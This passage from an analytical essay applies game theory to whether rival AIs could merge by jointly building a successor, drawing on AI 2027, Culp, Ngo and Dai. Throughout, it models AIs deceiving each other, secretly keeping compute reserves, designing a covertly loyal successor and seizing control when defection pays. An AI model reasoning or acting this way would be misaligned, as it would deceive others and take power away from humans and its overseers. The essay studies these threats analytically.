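All of these models were playing for points they had no use for afterwards, and losing did them no harm. A model that cooperates in round ten may value cooperation for its own sake, as a security seeker does, or it may not have reasoned about what round ten means. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. The difference would matter a great deal in a merger, because an AI of the second kind might start to defect once the stakes made it worth thinking harder.

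The models' apparent preferences are also easy to change. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than a player pursuing its own payoff would, and responded too little to incentives. The games were short, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice, so the results don't show how the model would behave when the last round is far off. Further training on a small set of worked examples made the model either consistently selfish or consistently moral, and the change carried over to other tasks, such as setting prices.

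Ordinary model updates can change cooperation rates just as much. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. An AI with lasting goals would presumably not change them because of one extra sentence in a prompt, so cooperation rates that depend this much on wording and model version are a poor guide to how such an AI would behave.

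The last round of these games also did not resemble the last step of a merger. It was worth the same few points as the other rounds, and both players were still there afterwards, so none of the models had a chance to win control.

AIs may have one advantage over people here, because researchers can look inside them. Das and Dube decoded their model's internal activity and found words such as "exploit" among the likely candidates about 600 tokens (short pieces of text) before the model wrote anything of the kind. If rival AIs could read each other's intentions like this, they would not have to infer them from past behaviour. However, the method needs full access to the other system, and so far it has only picked out related words in a small model. Predicting a betrayal that a capable AI was trying to hide would be much harder.

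## Which of these games would an AI merger be?

Small concessions can reveal a trustworthy rival only if some rivals are trustworthy, and it is not obvious that any AIs competing for resources would be.

### Could an AI prefer sharing to winning?

Suppose two AIs have agreed on a successor that will spend 50 of 100 units on each one's goal. If either could be certain of seizing everything at the last step without a fight, it would have 100 units for its goal instead of 50. An AI that wants resources only for that goal would take all 100, however well it had behaved until then. If every AI is like this, they are all greedy players and t is zero.

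But an attempt to seize everything may fail. An AI that would succeed 40% of the time, and otherwise lose everything, can expect 40 units from cheating, so it prefers its share of 50. That makes it a security seeker, even though it cares only about its own goal. An AI's type therefore depends on its situation as well as its values, and can change from one step to the next.

Attitudes to risk matter too. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, deals with bargains between humans and AIs, but its arithmetic also applies to two AIs. An AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and values twice the resources twice as much, would want more than half of the universe's resources in return for not trying. An AI that values each extra unit less than the last would settle for far less. In the paper's main example, the AI values a wealth of w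 dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which barely rises after the first few hundred dollars. Even if this AI thought humans were only 51% likely to pay, it would prefer an offer of about $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe. An AI with a ten-thousandth of that risk aversion would want about $3.94 million.

An AI like this would find half of the resources nearly as good as all of them. It would finish a merger unless it thought cheating was more likely to succeed than its rival was to keep the deal. But Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that risk aversion doesn't restrain an AI that is nearly sure of winning. An AI may be nearly sure once its rival has handed over almost everything. An AI can also be too risk-averse. It would then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating, and in a merger it might secretly keep back a small reserve.

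### Promises, shared goals and doubt

Some AIs might also value keeping agreements for its own sake. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "procedural values" for commitments such as honesty, as distinct from the ends an agent ultimately wants. In a discussion of his post *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo gave the example of honesty boxes in small towns, which work because people with different aims can trust each other not to steal. Dai saw no need for a new concept, because a thief in a small town runs a small risk of being noticed, and the loss of reputation would far outweigh a free item. Dai allowed that people may follow such rules out of habit, because they can't work out the best action every time, but doubted that this would matter much when the stakes are large.

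Ngo replied that people's group instils honesty in them, much as reinforcement learning could instil it in an AI, rather than people first calculating that honesty benefits them and then storing the result. At the last step of a merger, an AI that keeps promises only for the sake of its reputation has no reason to keep its last promise if nobody will be left to think badly of it, but an AI trained to be honest might keep it anyway.

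Dai and Ngo also disagreed about whether shared goals would be enough for AIs to trust each other. Two AIs could agree on a compromise and each rewrite itself to pursue it, instead of building a successor. Dai argued that they would then have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo objected that people can share values without trusting each other, like citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together. Dai answered that these citizens don't share values in the relevant sense, since each would prefer that somebody else take the risk. Two AIs with the same beliefs and the same ranking of all possible histories of the world would have no such conflict.

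Ngo agreed about the citizens but thought such AIs could still distrust each other, because each might doubt that the other really had the same values. Suppose A is 90% sure that its rival has adopted the compromise. A unit of resources is worth 1 to A if either A or a sincere partner holds it, and nothing if an insincere partner does. Handing it over is therefore worth 0.9 on average, so A should keep it unless a sincere partner could make over 11% better use of it. If both AIs reason like this, they are back in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Dai's argument works for AIs that know they share values, but two rivals would start with only each other's word for it, as in the case Ngo had in mind.

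Doubt can also help a merger. If A sees even a small chance that its rival keeps agreements, t is above zero and the early steps may be worth taking, as in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. The last step requires much more confidence. Suppose A would have 40 units if both sides stopped just before the last step, 50 if both completed it, and nothing if its rival betrayed it at that point. A should go ahead only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. If A initially saw only a 1% chance that its rival was honest, Kydd's window would be so narrow that A could hardly rely on concessions to raise its confidence to 80%.

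### What would a cheat gain or lose?

AIs with no attachment to honesty can still finish a merger if it passes the last-step test, B + D ≥ s + W. Nobody can measure these amounts for AIs that do not exist yet, but we can say whether some features of AIs would raise or lower them.

The benefit of avoiding a war could be enormous but, as before, it adds as much to W as to B if a cheat could take control without a fight. AIs may also mind war less than humans would. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) argues that highly capable AIs might not avoid costly conflicts, meaning those where every party would have preferred some other outcome, and that a conflict humans would find costly might not be costly to the AIs. If an AI does not care about the destruction, the threat of war adds less to D than a human might suppose.

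W is likely to grow as the merger proceeds, and is largest for the last AI to keep independent control. D is likely to shrink, because a rival that has given up its weapons can't retaliate. If only two powerful AIs exist, a cheat also doesn't need to worry about what others think. A penalty deters only if the rival discovers the cheating in time. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected penalty is only 2 when the full penalty is 20. This suggests that a simple merger, in which the successor does nothing to protect itself, would end in a prisoner's dilemma with a large reward for cheating.

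Copying has mixed effects. An AI can copy what its rival knows and then no longer need the rival, which lowers B. Copying also makes shutdown less final. An AI could leave a dormant copy that would wake and retaliate if its rival cheated, which raises D. But the rival couldn't tell this copy from one kept for treachery, and neither AI could easily prove that it had no copies.

AIs could exchange data in thousands of small rounds a day, but they can't replace hardware that fast. If the physical handover takes months, rapid progress in AI research could change the balance of power several times before the handover ends. A gap in capability raises W for the stronger AI, because it needs less luck to win, and makes its cheating harder for the weaker AI to detect.

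### A successor that fights back

These estimates change if the successor can defend the deal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years of AI, describes a merger of this kind. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it runs on. In one ending, Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs. In the other, its overriding aim is to enforce a treaty that gives the stronger American AI most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest.

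Each step of this merger replaces a batch of chips. In the treaty ending, factories make tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. Over several months, each side installs them in its data centres, at a pace that lets both finish at around the same time. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this needs no trust or goodwill, because the new chips help to enforce the treaty. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

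This reverses the odds in the earlier table, which assumed that the successor stayed out of a fight between a cheat and its rival. Suppose each AI starts with ten equal units and hands one to the successor at each step, and the successor always fights alongside the victim. Fearon's formula then gives these chances, where a higher value of a again makes a small lead more decisive.

| Step at which one AI cheats | Resources (cheat : rival and successor) | Cheat's chance if a = 1 | Cheat's chance if a = 5 |
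|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 : 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 7 : 13 | 35% | 4% |
| 7 | 4 : 16 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 2 : 18 | 10% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 1 : 19 | 5% | Almost zero |

The cheat's chance now falls at every step instead of rising. The row for step four matches the 30% example because the cheat has handed over three of its ten units by then.

If one AI cheats, its odds of winning depend only on how much it has handed over itself, because whatever its rival has handed over will still fight on the rival's side. Conceding first therefore doesn't weaken an AI against its rival, even though it can't take the concession back.

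The most dangerous time is now the beginning. Suppose that a war would destroy 20 of 100 units and that the merger would give each AI 50. An AI that cheats at step one can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 units, and one that cheats later can expect less, so neither AI has a reason to cheat. But a surprise attack at step one would be worthwhile if it added more than 12.5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning, as in the earlier example of a first strike. By step four, surprise would have to add at least 27.5 percentage points, even if *a* = 1. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that an AI would soon lose a lot by defecting. This would shorten the dangerous period.

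Secret cheating also becomes harder over time. Either side could hide a data centre, but once most of that side's infrastructure runs the successor, the successor there has a duty to search for hidden sites. An AI that cheats at the last step with a small reserve faces opposition from almost everything else. W is then close to zero and D is large, so the last step easily passes the test.

All of this depends on the successor being what both sides think it is. An AI that secretly designed the successor to be loyal to it could gain 100 units instead of 50 without a fight. If discovery led to a war worth 40 to it, it would still try unless its rival had at least a five-in-six chance of catching it. If discovery led only to a corrected design, it would always have reason to try. The decisive step is therefore approving the design, which happens before anyone replaces a chip.

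### Interlocked copies and a year of danger

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, helped develop another scenario with two different arrangements. In the first, a Chinese AI called Deep-1 and an American one called Agent-4 combine hundreds of thousands of their running copies into one interdependent organisation. According to the scenario, each AI would do best to cooperate while cooperation helps and defect once it can seize power alone. Neither defects, because neither is ever in a position to do so and each would probably be powerless against the United States without the other.

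In the alliance between Agent-4 and Deep-1, both AIs keep their own goals and build no successor, so it isn't a full merger. It also has no known last step from which cooperation could unravel. But the alliance protects each AI only while its partner needs it. Agent-4 contributes knowledge of how to build better AIs, which it can't take back, and within weeks Deep-1 is nearly as capable as Agent-4. After that, the alliance holds together mainly because of the threat from outside. If that threat faded, Deep-1 would have much less reason to share.

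The second arrangement includes Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its developers. The three AIs agree that the Chinese AI will get 50% of the resources of space and the others 25% each, and they design a successor to enforce the division. The successor has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough new chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new AIs on them. The first new chips arrive in the spring, and by the end of the year the successor runs on most of the world's AI chips.

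The shutdown is a reversible step that holds the balance of power roughly steady while the irreversible replacement goes ahead. A side that detects cheating can switch its data centres back on. But detection is weak when it matters most. The parties hope to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. If 10% is running openly, a hidden 5% would be half as large as the open share, and its owner could use it to train new AIs. The deal could collapse at any time during this period, and two of the AIs remain ready to attempt a takeover if it does.

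Once the successor is running on most chips, the original AIs wait for their shares. The scenario leaves out the last of the four stages proposed in 2017, in which both originals shut down. The AIs are fairly sure that they have built the agreement into the successor's goals. The author thought the deal could plausibly hold or fail, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model. The scenario is therefore useful as a design, but its outcome is not evidence that the design would work.

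### Can the weaker AI check the successor?

Both scenarios require the AIs to understand what they have built. Dai expected this to be easier than checking an existing AI, since both parties can watch the construction. But watching can show them only which program the successor runs, not everything it will do. As *Self-modification as a game theory problem* points out, an agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself, whether that agent is a rival or its own successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the design to become easy once somebody has worked out how to give superhuman AIs the intended goals. A method that could make an AI follow its developer's rules could also make it follow a treaty.

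In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen Culp finds the scenario's merger implausible because the two AIs are so unequal. The weaker one would struggle to tell whether the stronger was deceiving it about the successor. Culp compares this to the lemon problem in economics, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad used car won't pay full price for a good one. The weaker AI would demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than the stronger one would give.

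In the earlier war over 100 units, A could expect 48 units from fighting and its rival 32, so A would give up at most 52 to avoid a war. If the rival is only 80% sure that the successor is honest, and would get nothing from a dishonest one, it needs a promise of 40 units instead of 32. If it is less than about 62% sure, even a promise of 52 units is too little.

Greater inequality makes checking harder but also gives the weaker side less to lose. If A had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72 units from war and its rival only 8. A could offer up to 28, and the rival would accept that if it were at least 29% sure that the successor would honour the deal. A deal becomes impossible only if A can win without much damage. Culp thinks this unlikely, because even a much weaker AI might persuade its government to threaten or bomb the other's data centres. Culp intuitively estimates a 69.9%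 chance that the weaker AI would have enough leverage for a deal if negotiating cost nothing.

Culp also objects that designing, checking and agreeing on a successor could take so long that somebody else builds a more capable AI first. The 2026 scenario addresses this with a ban on AI research during the handover, but the ban requires the cooperation of every country with enough computing power to disrupt the deal.

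Culp also doubts that AIs could combine their goals, because a model's values are bound up with its whole architecture. Culp gives a 90.1% chance that the stronger AI would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. This is a serious objection to a successor that inherits both sets of goals, but a weaker one to a successor that only enforces a division of resources, since each AI can pursue its own goal with its share. But the original AIs, or accurate copies, must then survive to use those shares, so the merger is never complete.

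As an alternative, Culp suggests a lottery to decide which AI to delete. Suppose that fighting has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger in control and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker in control. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20 would double each side's chance of ending up in control. But, as Culp recognises, something would have to make the loser accept the result, which is the problem Powell found with lotteries between states. The losing AI would have to give up everything in one irreversible step, for nothing in return. The two AIs could instead hold many small draws, each for a little of the hardware, but the results would average out to roughly an 80–20 split, and the AIs would still need a way to stop either side from seizing the other's share.
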